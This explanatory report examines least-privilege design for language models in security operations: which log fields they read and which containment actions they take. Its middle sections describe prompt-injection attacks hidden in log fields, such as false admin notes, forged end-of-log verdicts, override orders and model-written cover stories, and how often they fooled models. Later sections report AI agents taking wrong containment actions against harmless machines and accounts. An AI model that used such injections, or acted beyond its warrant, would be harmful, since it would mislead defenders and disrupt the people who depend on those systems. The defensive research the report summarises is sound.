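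The result may be harder to repeat on ordinary office computers. The events came from machines running a remote-controlled browser and related programs, and only 266 different program names appeared among 155 million events. More varied activity would probably cause some false alarms. AMIDES also needs extra computing power, a largely attack-free history of events, and retraining whenever the rules or the company's normal activity change significantly. Because it learns from the rules, it isn't designed to find attacks that resemble none of them.

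## What data should the model be allowed to read?

A model should read only the fields needed for its task, for two reasons. Data can leak through a model, for example when a summary repeats a password. An attacker can also steer a model through prompt injection, for example with text that makes it classify a break-in as a routine test. Prompt injection also increases the risk of leaks, because the attacker can try to make the model reveal whatever else it has read.

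### Sorting the fields of one log entry

Suppose an online shop wants a language model to spot attempts at SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form in the hope that the shop's database will run it. One entry in the web server's log might contain these fields:

| Field | Example | Needed for the task? | Secret or personal? | Attacker-controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
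| Time | 00:24:07 UTC | Yes | No | No |
| Source address | 203.0.113.45 | Only to link requests | Yes | No |
| Account name | mjones | No | Yes | Yes, in a login attempt |
| Search term | shoes' OR 1=1 | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Session cookie | 9f3c71... | No | Yes | Yes |
| Browser name | Firefox on Windows | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Result code | 200 (success) | Yes | No | No |
| Size of reply | 48,210 bytes | Yes | No | No |

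A field is "attacker-controlled" here if visitors can write their own text in it. The time field doesn't count, because visitors can choose when to send a request but can't put a sentence in that field.

The shop should remove the session cookie from the requests the model reads. Anyone who has the cookie can act as the customer until it expires, and the model can usually recognise SQL injection in a search box without it. The source address is useful only for showing that forty requests came from the same visitor, and a label such as "visitor 12" does that just as well.

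The search term is harder to handle because it is needed as evidence but controlled by the attacker. Replacing visitors' text with neutral labels, as AIOpsShield does, would remove that evidence. Ordinary code could instead pass on only the text's length and number of quotation marks, since an attacker can't hide an instruction in a count. But a search for "O'Brien" also contains a quotation mark, and a model given only these counts can't distinguish it from an attack.

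Which data the model needs also depends on the task. If the shop were looking for stolen accounts, the model would need to know which requests came from the same account and session, but it wouldn't need the real name or cookie.

### How data leaks

Data can leak without an attacker. A company that uses a hosted model sends its records to another company's computers. The model's answers then go into tickets and reports, which may be open to more people than the original records were.

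*Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,359 vulnerabilities collected from 523 applications that use decision models. A decision model reads text and returns a fixed type of answer, such as a yes or no with a probability, instead of writing prose. The most common type of vulnerability, with 202 cases, was sending sensitive data where it should not go. The second most common, with 174, was exposing private data through outputs, logs or stored files. Together they made up 28% of the total, but the researchers rated only seven of these 376 cases as high-impact. The applications had many purposes besides security, so the counts don't show how often such leaks would happen in a SOC.

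One application searched its records for secrets before sending them to the model. Its filter looked for the label "api_key", which marks a password that one program uses with another. The filter didn't allow for a closing quotation mark after the label, so when the label was quoted, it let the key through. Another application sent reports to an approved address but followed any redirection from there, so a confidential report could reach an unapproved address.

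These filters are hard to get right. Li and colleagues found 198 vulnerabilities that attackers could still exploit after developers had tried to fix them. In 84 of these, the attempted fix included measures such as filtering out secrets or restricting where the application stored them. These measures often covered only some formats or routes.

Listing the fields that the model may receive is safer than searching for data it may not receive. A new field then stays out until someone adds it to the list, which follows the 1975 principle of fail-safe defaults. The list doesn't keep sensitive data out of free-text fields, since a customer may type a password into the search box by mistake.

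Data is also hard to take back once a model has used it. Siva Kumar and colleagues described a system that raises a user's risk score if the user communicates with suspicious accounts. They left open whether a company that has to delete one person's records under European privacy law should also recalculate the scores of everyone that person wrote to.

### Can a log entry mislead the model that reads it?

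*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) measured how often attackers could mislead a model through the logs. It assumed an attacker who has no account on the system and doesn't know the model's instructions, but can send traffic that the system records. This attacker can write to fields such as the browser name, the requested address, the request body and the username in a login attempt.

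For each test they generated 200 log entries, 120 malicious and 80 harmless, and added a text to one randomly chosen field of each malicious entry. They used four kinds of text:

- a direct order to ignore earlier instructions and call the entry benign
- a false claim of authority, such as a note from a "SOC admin" that the entry is approved
- forged structure, such as a fake marker for the end of the log followed by a verdict of "benign"
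- an order made to look like encoded data

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then labelled each entry, summarised it or recommended a response. The researchers tried each task with no defence and with each of three defences. The first put tags around every field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The second used the same tags and replaced suspicious phrases with a "filtered" label. The third used the tags and restricted the model's output to set answers, such as "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious". Four texts, three tasks and four defence settings made 48 conditions.

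Direct orders never got a malicious entry labelled benign, and orders disguised as encoded data failed at every task. The other two kinds of text worked much better. False claims of authority hid 82 of 120 malicious entries (68%) from the undefended classifier. Forged structure succeeded in 96% of undefended summaries, where success meant that the summary left out the attack, played it down or accepted the false verdict. In one case, the model described an entry containing an obvious SQL injection as routine traffic.

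Success rates for these two kinds of text varied with the defence:

| Defence | False authority, labels | False authority, summaries | Forged structure, labels | Forged structure, summaries | Average over all texts and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 49% | 17% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Tags | 15% | 44% | 17% | 75% | 17.3% |
| Tags and phrase filter | 22% | 35% | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Tags and restricted output | 33% | 24% | 16% | 38% | 11.8% |

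The averages in the last column understate the strength of the attacks, because half of the conditions used orders that almost never worked. An attacker would presumably choose the texts that work. For false authority and forged structure alone, the average across all three tasks fell from 50.5% without a defence to 23.5% with restricted output.

The phrase filter and the restricted output had similar averages, and the researchers didn't test them together. The combination might do better than either alone, since in summaries the filter was stronger against forged structure and the restricted output was stronger against false authority.

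### Why restricting the output was not enough

The restriction on the model's answers applies only after it has read the entry. If a false note has led the model to wrongly classify the entry as harmless, it can still answer "benign". That answer has to be permitted because most real log entries are benign, and code that checks only the form of the answer can't detect when it is wrong.

Restricting the output even seems to have made one attack more successful. False claims of authority succeeded in 15% of labelling attempts with tags alone, and in 33% with tags and restricted output. With 120 malicious entries in each condition, this gap is unlikely to be chance. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the model's deference to the false authority led it to answer "benign" more often when it had fewer answers to choose from, but they did not test this explanation.

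Restricting the model's output protects better against leaks. A model that can answer only "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious" can't repeat a password in a summary. Each answer carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information, so an attacker would need many answers to extract a long secret.

### Do these results hold for newer models?

Pandey and Bhujang tested one small model, well behind those available at the end of 2026, on artificial logs. They also showed how quickly such evidence goes out of date. They wrote a simple program to imitate a model's behaviour as earlier research had described it, and it predicted that direct orders would hide 92% of malicious entries from an undefended classifier. In fact, the orders hid none. Pandey and Bhujang's own percentages could be just as wrong for a current model.

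The paper doesn't report how the model handled malicious entries with no added text. Ordinary mistakes probably don't explain the results, because the disguised orders never succeeded on the same tasks. However, an odd-looking order may itself have made the model more likely to treat the entry as malicious.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested two newer Google models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 4, in a simulated company network. The models decided whether to close alerts and were instructed to treat every field as untrusted data. Fixed orders in the attacker's fields had almost no effect, causing Flash-Lite to close one attack case and Gemini 4 to close none.

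Plausible cover stories worked better. Another model wrote the text, was given only the verdict, and tried again after each failure. One successful text presented a debugging tool as something the engineering team had authorised for an urgent repair. Among the attacks that each model did not close without added text, Flash-Lite closed 22% after one attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 17% after one attempt and still 17% after four, the most Canale allowed it. There were only 27 such attacks for Flash-Lite and 24 for Gemini 4, so the difference after one attempt means little.

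Telling the model to ignore instructions in the data doesn't protect it from an attacker's cover story, because a cover story contains no instructions. The model has to check the story against a source that the attacker can't write to, such as the company's own list of approved repairs. Protecting a model from false claims can therefore require letting it read more data of this kind.

### Can training remove everything the task doesn't need?

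A company could train a model to reduce each record to the information that matters for the task, instead of choosing fields by hand. It could then send an outside security firm only the reduced record, a list of numbers, and hope that the firm learns nothing else about the employee. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) that, under common conditions, a reduced record cannot both be useful and keep everything else private. Papernot, a co-author, had pointed out in 2018 that nobody knew how to state the goal precisely.

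A privilege here is the ability to infer an attribute. Let X be the full login record, Y the login's correct label (malicious or harmless), and Z the reduced record. Let S be any other attribute, such as whether the employee is ill.

The answer Y may already reveal something about S. For example, a verdict that a login was suspicious may suggest that the employee was travelling. Stadler and colleagues call this the task's fundamental leakage. A company that wants the answer can't avoid it, so they count only what Z adds:

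leakage = log₂ (chance of guessing S from Z and Y / chance of guessing S from Y alone)

A reduced record meets their definition of least privilege at level γ if this leakage is at most γ for every possible S. At γ = 0, the record reveals nothing beyond the answer itself. One of their measures of usefulness has the same form:

usefulness = log₂ (chance of guessing Y from Z / chance of guessing Y without it)

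They proved that if every record leaves some doubt about the right answer, a reduced record that meets the definition at level γ can't have a usefulness above γ. Suppose half the logins in a sample are malicious, so a blind guess is right 50% of the time, and a guess made with the reduced record is right 90% of the time. The reduced record's usefulness is log₂ (0.9/0.5), or about 0.85. The security firm can then guess some other attribute at least 1.8 times as well with the reduced record as with the answer alone. This limit applies to any training method.

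The right answer is often uncertain in security, since a midnight login may come from an intruder or a colleague. The proof doesn't apply when the record determines the answer. For example, ordinary code can calculate from the log whether an account had more than five failed logins in an hour. The company can then share only that yes or no, which is perfect least privilege under this definition.

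### What the proof means for event data

The proof means a vendor can't truthfully promise that a useful reduced record reveals only whether a login is malicious, unless the record is always enough to determine that. The company has to decide which attributes it wants to protect, such as illness or location, and test whether someone could infer each of them from the record.

Training a model to hide one attribute may expose another. Stadler and colleagues trained networks on photographs of faces to recognise one attribute, such as smiling, and then tried to infer others from the networks' internal numbers. For every task, at least one other attribute leaked more than the network gained on the task. They then retrained each network to hide the attribute that had leaked most. This worked for that attribute, but in every case another leaked more than the network gained on the task. They found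 similar leaks in hospital records and census data, but they did not test event logs.

The proof relies on a leaked attribute that comes close to identifying the individual record, and it doesn't show that anyone cares about that attribute. Suppose the security firm receives only a yes or no for one of a million equally likely login records. The answer can double the firm's chance of guessing which record it was, from one in a million to two in a million. This counts as much as a doubling from 50% to 100%, but few employees would worry about an increase that small.

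The proof also sets only a minimum for the leakage, and a particular log could leak more. At the company with 20 malicious events in a million, always guessing "harmless" is right 99.998% of the time. Even a perfect detector barely improves on that, so by this measure the theorem guarantees almost no leakage, although the reduced records could still reveal a great deal.

Removing fields is still worthwhile because an outsider can't infer more from a record after a field is gone, and may infer much less. For example, if typed web addresses are the only sign that an employee is looking for another job, leaving them out keeps the job search private.

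### Limiting what the model can compute

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less: Least-Privilege Language Models*, limit the model's internal calculations instead of its data. They worry that a model trained to refuse a dangerous question still has the knowledge to answer it, so a cleverly worded prompt may draw out the answer. They define privilege as the set of calculations the model can reach while it processes a request.

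A language model works largely by multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of weights, called matrices. The researchers replace a matrix W with the product of two smaller ones, B and A, and use only the first g columns of B and the first g rows of A:

W(g) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + ... + B_gA_g

Here B₁ is the first column of B, A₁ is the first row of A, and so on. A lower g leaves fewer terms in the sum, which restricts what the layer can calculate. Cutting terms from a finished model ruins it, so the researchers retrain the model to work at both high and low values of g. Anyone running the model can then change g for each request and change it back afterwards.

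The experiments used three models with between half a billion and about one billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. One task was to say whether a string of letters contained "aba". Pythia-1B was right almost every time at the full setting of 2,048 terms, and 76% of the time at 128 terms. When the system started at 128 terms and used more only if the model was uncertain, it was right 89% of the time and used an average of 291 terms.

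On the same task, another model, Llama-3.2-1B, was still right 97% of the time at 128 terms. Removing 94% of the terms had hardly limited it, so the number of terms kept is a poor measure of ability. A company would have to test what each model can still do at each setting.

The researchers also reduced selected layers of a small Qwen model to suppress its knowledge of chemistry, or of chemistry and biology, with little effect on other subjects. In another test, they told Pythia-1B to write a poem about the moon instead of answering a question about brackets. At high settings, a simple classifier could still recover the right answer from the model's internal numbers, so the instruction had only hidden the answer. At low settings, the classifier did little better than chance.

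This method could suit a log-reading model that has no need for chemistry. It protects much less against the two dangers of reading, because the model still reads any password or attacker's cover story in the log. Raising the setting whenever the model is uncertain could help attackers, who can write confusing text on purpose. Rauba and colleagues say that the method does not guarantee safety on its own, and that further training or clever prompts may recover suppressed abilities.

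### Limiting data for each judgement

Li and colleagues propose applying least privilege to each judgement an application asks a model to make, rather than to the application as a whole. An application may be allowed to read a record but not to send it to a model provider, and different questions require different parts of the record.

For example, a company might ask a model whether the hour of the midnight login is unusual and whether the browser name contains an attack. The model needs only the hour and the account's past hours to answer the first question, and only the browser name to answer the second. If the company asks both in one request, an attacker who sets the browser name can also influence the judgement about the hour, which separate requests would prevent.

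The study suggests three ways to find out which data a judgement needs. Developers could trace where sensitive data goes in the program. They could remove one piece of data at a time and measure whether the answers get worse. They could also test whether a less detailed version works as well, such as an age group instead of a date of birth. These are proposals for research that the study didn't test.

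Removing one field at a time can be misleading when two fields carry the same information. If a record contains both a city and a time zone, the model may do equally well if either one is removed but fail if both are. Testing every combination of ten fields takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tests, so developers would probably have to test groups of related fields instead.

Splitting the data also gives less privacy than it might seem to if every request goes to the same provider, because the provider can put the pieces back together when the requests contain the same account label.

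Sending too little data can itself be a security flaw. Li and colleagues traced 154 vulnerabilities to poor screening or redaction of the model's input, and 68 to incomplete or inaccurate context. In one application, a model had to approve commands before they ran. Some commands started a script, which is a file containing further commands. The application originally didn't show the model the script's contents, so the model was approving actions it couldn't see.

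### What a missing field costs

Siva Kumar and colleagues built another Azure detector to flag logins outside working hours, such as one to open confidential material at midnight on a weekend. The logs recorded all times in Greenwich Mean Time. To convert them to local time, the detector needed the user's location, which it could have estimated from the IP address, the number that identifies a device's connection to the internet. But the team had withheld IP addresses for privacy, so the detector couldn't tell whether it was midnight where the user was.

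Without the computer's location, the detector couldn't determine whether the Administrator's login at 00:24 was during working hours. It was the middle of the night in London, but 11:24 on Thursday in Sydney and 19:24 on Wednesday in New York. The detector couldn't reliably identify weekends either, because they fall on different days in parts of the Middle East.

The team had a good reason to withhold the IP addresses. European regulators treated an IP address as personal data, while American courts had held that it identifies a computer, not a person. A company operating in both places may have to hide different fields in each, which makes it harder to use the same model everywhere.

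The detector needed the user's local time rather than the address. Where the law allows it, ordinary code could read the address, look up the time zone, and pass only the local hour and day to the model. This would still reveal roughly where the user was, and could identify the only employee in a remote time zone, but it would reveal much less than the full address. A detector could also compare each login with the account's usual hours in Greenwich Mean Time. This requires no location, but would raise false alarms when people travel. Siva Kumar and colleagues don't report trying either approach.

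Other experiments give some idea of how many attacks a system can miss when a field is missing. In Canale's simulation, Flash-Lite normally received tables that linked people to their devices and accounts. Without these tables, the share of attacks that the system found fell from 30% to 21%, and false alarms did not decrease.

*Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) shows that a seemingly sensible choice of fields can also remove part of an attack. The researchers tested models on web requests and kept only the requested address, the body and two headers, which are extra fields that a browser sends with each request. They dropped the other headers because those described the one browser used for recording or contained session data such as cookies. In 126 (20%) of the 624 published templates they examined for attacks on recent vulnerabilities, part of the attack was in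 a dropped header. They left those attacks out of their tests, but a shop that gave its model the same fields would have to detect them from whatever remained.

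## Which actions should the model be allowed to take?

A model should act without approval only when the action affects few people or machines and staff can undo it quickly. Other actions should wait for a person, unless waiting would do more damage than a mistake. A company can usually work out in advance how many people or machines an action would affect and how quickly staff could undo it, but finding out how often a model acts wrongly is harder. Published figures range from 1% or less of containment actions, according to one vendor, to 82.5% of simulated incidents.

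### Reach and reversibility

Suppose the model concludes that an intruder was behind the Administrator's midnight login. Its possible responses range from raising an alert to deleting the account:

| Action | Who a mistake affects | How staff undo it | Suitable limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | The analysts | Close the alert | Daily cap |
| Recommend a response | The analyst who reads it | Ignore it | Original records shown beside it |
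| Block an outside address for an hour | Anyone connecting from that address | Wait for it to expire | Time limit, protected addresses |
| Isolate a machine | Its user and anyone who depends on it | Reconnect it | Time limit, cap, approval for servers |
| Disable an account | Its owner and any programs that use it | Re-enable it | Cap, approval for administrators |
| Delete a file or account | Anyone who needs it | Restore a backup, if one exists | Approval every time |

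The order is approximate because the same action has much wider effects on a login server than on a laptop. The enforcement layer therefore has to check the target as well as the action.

Undoing an action also doesn't undo all its effects. Staff can re-enable an account in a minute, but a salesperson who was locked out all morning has still lost that working time. Deletion is the easiest action to withhold from a model, because quarantining a suspicious file also stops it from running, and staff can restore it later.

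*SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for a SOC agent, lets the agent take reversible actions by itself, such as isolating an email or ending a login session, but requires a person's authorisation for irreversible ones, such as wiping data or destroying a credential. The agent must also write an undo script for each action it proposes, and an analyst can run the script with one click. Before any containment action, the system tries the command on a simulated copy of the network. This could show, for example, that the action would cut off the only working DNS server, which other computers need to look up addresses. The test can catch only the dependencies that the copy includes.

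### Matching limits to actions

Requiring an analyst's approval makes sense for actions that staff can't undo and for actions on machines that many others depend on. The analyst should see the original records as well as the model's explanation, because an agent can make a false diagnosis look well researched, as in the experiments by Pasquini and colleagues.

A time limit works well for blocks and isolation. If the model wrongly isolates a warehouse computer at 6 p.m. and nobody notices until 9 a.m. the next day, a four-hour limit would cut the outage from 15 hours to four. But it would also reconnect a computer that an intruder really controlled, so the system should alert an analyst before the limit expires so they can extend the isolation.

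Caps limit the total damage the model can do, but attackers can exploit them. If the model may isolate 50 machines a day, an intruder who provokes 50 needless isolations can then work without interference from the model until midnight. Once the model reaches its cap, the enforcement layer should send further requests to an analyst instead of discarding them.

A list of protected assets names the machines and accounts, such as login servers, that the model can't act on without approval. But the model then can't automatically contain an intruder who takes over a protected machine. Microsoft argues for acting on critical systems, because they produce fewer harmless events and a detection there is more likely to be real. A company could choose a middle option and allow only milder actions on these machines.

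Automatic undo reverses an action when something goes wrong afterwards. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes an agent that repairs a very large network. A small percentage of its attempted actions triggered an automatic rollback, and all of these recovered within the time allowed. Security teams may find this hard to copy. Software can detect a bad network repair because it disrupts traffic, but isolating a laptop stops its normal traffic whether or not the isolation was a mistake, so the first sign of an error may be a phone call from the user.

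### Choosing from a closed list

A language model that writes its own commands could write almost any command. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can only choose from six actions: block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script built from a prepared template.

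Suppose a log shows hundreds of failed logins from the address 203.0.113.45. The response then goes through these steps:

1. The model returns the action "block address" and the argument 203.0.113.45.
2. A central server checks that the action is on the list.
3. The server checks that the argument has the form of an internet address.
4. The server inserts the address into a ready-made firewall command for the operating system in question.
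5. Further checks confirm that the command uses an approved program and contains no characters that could start a second command.
6. A small program on the target machine runs the command.

If an attacker tricked the model into returning an address followed by a command to erase the disk, the argument would fail the third step. The attacker can still influence which action the model chooses and which target it names. The server limits the number of actions in each cycle and makes each rule wait before acting on the same target again.

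Koutidis and colleagues tested the system with three simulated attacks, using a fairly small language model that ran on their own computer. The attacks produced 54 alerts, and the model proposed 41 actions:

| Simulated attack | Actions proposed | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing passwords | 36 address blocks | Right action and target |
| Opening a remote command session | 1 process kill | Right action, wrong target |
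| Misusing a valid account | 4 address blocks | Wrong action; disabling the account was right |

None of the 41 actions ran, because the researchers had set the system to require manual approval. Each proposal came 19 to 58 seconds after the alert.

The model was right in 36 of 41 cases, or 88%, but this is weak evidence about its judgement. All 36 correct actions came from one scenario and named the attacker's address, so they resemble one correct decision repeated 36 times. One alert in that scenario did contain an injected instruction, which the model didn't follow.

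One of the five errors was a process kill, for which the model copied a value from the wrong field of the alert instead of the process number in the log. Koutidis and colleagues report that the format check would have rejected this value. The other four errors were address blocks, which would have passed every check because blocking an address is a permitted action and the addresses were valid.

The researchers count these four errors as contained because the model chose only actions on the allowed list. Blocking the attacker's address would have done little harm, but an intruder with a stolen password can often connect from another address. The list also includes deleting files and disabling users, so a different wrong choice could do serious damage.

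### A valid address can belong to the wrong machine

The format check accepts any of the roughly 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses. One of them may belong to the company's own DNS server or its largest customer. If the model names that address, either by mistake or because an attacker wrote it into a log, the check will accept it and the template will build a valid command to block a harmless machine.

A list of protected addresses would prevent the worst of these errors. The enforcement layer could also require the target to appear in the records that triggered the alert, which would stop the model from acting on an address it made up. This check would fail if an attacker could put a harmless address in those records. For example, some web servers record a visitor's address from a header that the visitor can forge. The layer should therefore check the target against a source that the attacker can't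 write to, such as the firewall's record of connections.

### Filtering injected text

Koutidis and colleagues also placed a filter between the model and the rest of the system, using ready-made checks from the NeMo Guardrails toolkit. One check looks for injected instructions in the input, and another looks for personal data and network details in the output. Each check is itself a call to a language model.

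A test of the filter used 200 log entries with malicious text and 1,000 ordinary ones. Without the filter, the model recognised 50 of the malicious entries, a detection rate of 25.0%. With the filter, the detection rate rose to 94.5% (189 entries), and the filter wrongly blocked one ordinary entry.

The median delay rose from 0.31 seconds to 14.14 seconds, because an entry that passes the filter needs three model calls in a row. This delay matters little if an analyst will take several minutes to approve the action, but it would be far too long for deciding whether to let each employee log in. A smaller model that screened entries first cut the median delay to 0.18 seconds, but recall fell to 58.0%.

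Ordinary code that detects disguises, such as look-alike letters from other alphabets, was a better addition. It caught all 50 disguised entries without calling a model or blocking any ordinary entry. Combined with the full filter, it raised recall to 95.0%.

The 94.5% figure may not hold against a careful attacker. The researchers took the malicious text from public collections of prompts designed to make models misbehave and placed it inside log entries. Pasquini and colleagues found that filters can do much worse against messages tailored to the incident.

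The filter could also help an attacker. A blocked entry never reaches the main model, so an intruder might add an obvious injection to a log entry to keep the model from reading the rest of that entry. A company can remove this advantage by raising an alert for every blocked entry.

### PocketAgents and the cost of a malformed report

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) limits an agent's investigation as well as its actions. Each agent has a manifest, a file that lists what can start the agent, which actions it may request, and which fields its final report must contain. The manifest also limits how many times the agent can search the telemetry and how many records each search can return. The agent can read the telemetry but not change it.

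The agent's final answer must be a report in which each field has a fixed type. For example, the field for whether an attack is confirmed must be true or false. Ordinary code rejects the report if a required field is missing or if the manifest doesn't list the requested action.

The researchers ran the agents on a simulated company network, against an attack modelled on the ransomware group DarkSide. One agent looked for connections to the attacker's control server, and the other looked for stolen data leaving the network. Each could request only one action, a network block.

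In 13 of 18 trials, the agent blocked the attacker's connection and contained the attack on the first machine, with no files stolen. It did so 26 to 76 seconds after receiving its first prompt. In four trials the code rejected the report as malformed, and in one the agent decided that the evidence didn't confirm an attack. In all five, the attack ran to completion, infecting seven machines and stealing four files.

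Rejecting a malformed report is a fail-safe default, as "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975) used the term, because it leaves the network unchanged. But during an attack, leaving the network unchanged can do more harm than changing it. In one trial, the agent wrote eight well-formed reports during its investigation but left the report out of its final answer, which was rejected. Accepting the last of the eight might have stopped the attack, but it could also have caused a block based on a conclusion the agent had since dropped. Sending the rejected answer straight to an analyst would be safer.

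A better model would also help. GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, contained two of the six attacks it faced and produced three of the four malformed reports. GPT-5.2, the newest of the three models, contained all six.

One of GPT-5.2's trials shows why permitted actions should be narrow. The infected server had two connections to the same outside address, one carrying the company's monitoring data on port 9200 and the other going to the attacker on port 8888. The agent blocked only port 8888. If the agent had been allowed to block only the whole address, stopping the attacker would also have cut off the monitoring.

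All 13 blocks specified the attacker's address and port, but the researchers checked this only afterwards. The system didn't require a block's target to appear in the telemetry the agent had read.

Two gaps make the result hard to interpret. Every trial contained an attack, so the study can't show how often the agents would block ordinary traffic, and an agent that blocked too readily could have scored just as well. Barbieri and colleagues also didn't test an unrestricted version, so they can't say whether the limits prevented any harm, or how many of the four malformed answers would have led to a successful block under looser rules.

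### What a major product does automatically

Microsoft Defender, a widely used family of security products, has a feature called automatic attack disruption that contains attacks without waiting for approval. Microsoft lists four main actions: making other protected machines block contact with a suspicious device, isolating a device, disabling an account, and restricting what an account can do on protected machines. None of these deletes anything, and staff can undo all of them.

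Microsoft released isolation, the newest of the four, as a preview in May 2026. It has a time limit and applies only to ordinary workstations. On domain controllers (the servers that manage a company's accounts) and DNS servers, Defender instead blocks particular ports and leaves essential functions running, as trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* explains.

Microsoft reports that Defender isolated an employee's computer at the sales company QNET 128 seconds after two detectors flagged suspicious commands on it, without needing approval from anyone at QNET. Defender took 102 seconds to trigger the isolation and 26 to complete it, finishing before the attacker's next program could establish itself.

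According to the trackr.live analysis, a computer that sends all its traffic through a company's private network may lose contact with Microsoft's service once Defender isolates it. Staff might then be unable to release it remotely, so a company should test both isolation and release before it turns the feature on.

Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* describes how customers can exempt accounts, groups of devices and internet addresses from automated responses. Microsoft advises against these exemptions because they weaken protection. A customer who wants to turn the whole feature off has to open a support case.

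The approval settings are easy to misread. Attack disruption acts without manual approval on device groups set to any of the "semi" levels, and only "no automated response" exempts a group. Microsoft states this separately from the level names, so a customer who chooses "Semi - require approval for all folders" might reasonably expect a person to approve each containment action.

### Does 99% precision make automatic containment safe?

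Microsoft reports that Defender's detectors have a precision of at least 99% for containment actions, based on production data. At exactly 99%, a company with one containment a month would have a wrong one about every eight years. If all of Microsoft's customers together had 100,000 containments, about 1,000 would be wrong.

The figure describes Microsoft's detectors across its customers, and the rate could be worse at a company with unusual habits. According to the trackr.live analysis, Microsoft has not published an overall rate of wrong containment that would let outsiders check the figure.

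A response can also do more damage than the attack, even when detection is highly precise. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) studies how an attacker could provoke automatic containment to lock a company out of its own systems. In a test described in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), Enriquez set up a network with 18 accounts and imitated an intruder using several of them. Defender disabled all 18, including the domain administrator's, so nobody could manage the network.

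Defender correctly detected an attack under way, so many of these actions might have counted as correct in a measure of precision, but together they disabled too many accounts. A cap of three accounts an hour would have kept most of the accounts working, and requiring approval before disabling the last working administrator account would have let the company keep administrator access. Exempting every administrator would be riskier, because intruders want those accounts most.

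The test network was tiny. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Institute, which published the paper, told CSO Online that the main danger is leaving such features unconfigured. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper but recommended keeping attack disruption on and exempting particular accounts or devices where necessary.

Enriquez also described a 2025 incident in which Defender responded correctly to a stolen password by disabling the account and restricting logins on several devices. The analysts didn't realise Defender had done this, so they thought the attacker was spreading through the company and called in senior managers. Automatic actions therefore need clear labels, and Defender now marks affected incidents with a tag and a yellow banner.

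### Language models that act too readily

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measured wrong containment actions by language models with fewer restrictions. Four models each handled 40 simulated incidents, in which an attacker stole a password and moved towards the company's data over 15 steps. The models could search logs, read emails, isolate machines, block web domains and reset accounts.

| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Average step of first containment |
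|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often acted against harmless targets too. About three in ten containment actions were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks the most careful mainly because it acted in fewer incidents. It took at least one wrong action in 72% of the incidents where it acted, compared with 82.5% for GPT-5.2 and 70% for DeepSeek 3.2.

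The models looked up trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions. An enforcement layer could require this step by refusing to isolate a machine until the agent has retrieved a trusted record about it. This rule would have delayed about half of the actions in the experiment, including some correct ones.

All four models are less capable than the best ones available at the end of 2026. Every scenario contained injected text, and the instructions listed each containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use the tools. The percentages could therefore be too high for a current product.

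GPT-5.2 also took part in the PocketAgents trials, where it contained every attack and never blocked a harmless target. In those trials, it had only one permitted action and a fixed report to fill in. The two simulations differ in too many ways to attribute the improvement to these limits, but they show that a model's error rate in one setting is a poor predictor of its error rate in another.

### When waiting costs more than a mistake

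According to SANS, AI attackers gain privileges and move between machines about 47 times as fast as human benchmarks. A step that takes a person an hour would take such an attacker about 77 seconds, which is less time than Defender needed at QNET. But some attacks leave time for approval. In one incident SANS describes, the attacking agent took four days to go from first reconnaissance to a full attack.

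Canale compared automatic containment with human review in a simulation with 73 attacks:

| Policy | Attacks contained | Median time to contain | Reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every alert | 32 | 28.7 minutes | 76 |
| The model acts if at least 80% confident | 17 | 8.9 minutes | 6 |

Automatic containment was about three times as fast, but it contained only about half as many attacks. This was probably because the model could also close alerts it judged harmless, so no analyst saw them. A company could let the model contain machines immediately but let only people close alerts. That combination might keep much of the speed while missing fewer attacks, but Canale didn't test it.

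The automatic policy took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless activity. In one case, it isolated an engineer who was working on an incident. Raising the required confidence to 95% still left 1.3 wrong actions out of 14 a day, so the model's stated confidence is a weak safeguard.

Whether to wait for approval depends on the costs on both sides. Let p be the chance that the proposed action is right, D the extra damage an attacker does during the wait, and C the cost of a wrong action that a reviewer would have prevented. Acting at once is better when

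p × D > (1 − p) × C

With 14 right actions out of 16, p, the estimated probability that an action is right, is 0.875. Acting at once is therefore better if C, the harm from a wrong action, is less than seven times D, the harm from delaying a right one. Suppose wrongly isolating a laptop loses four hours of work, and waiting would let an intruder reach one more machine, which takes ten hours to rebuild. Acting at once would save an expected 0.875 × 10 = 8.75 hours and lose an expected 0.125 × 4 = 0.5 hours, so the model should act.

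If 10,000 people need a login server, isolating it by mistake for an hour loses 10,000 hours of work, and the right-hand side becomes 1,250. Isolating it at once is then worthwhile only if waiting would lose more than about 1,430 hours. An intruder on that server might do that much damage, but a company would usually do better to let the model take a milder action, such as blocking one port.

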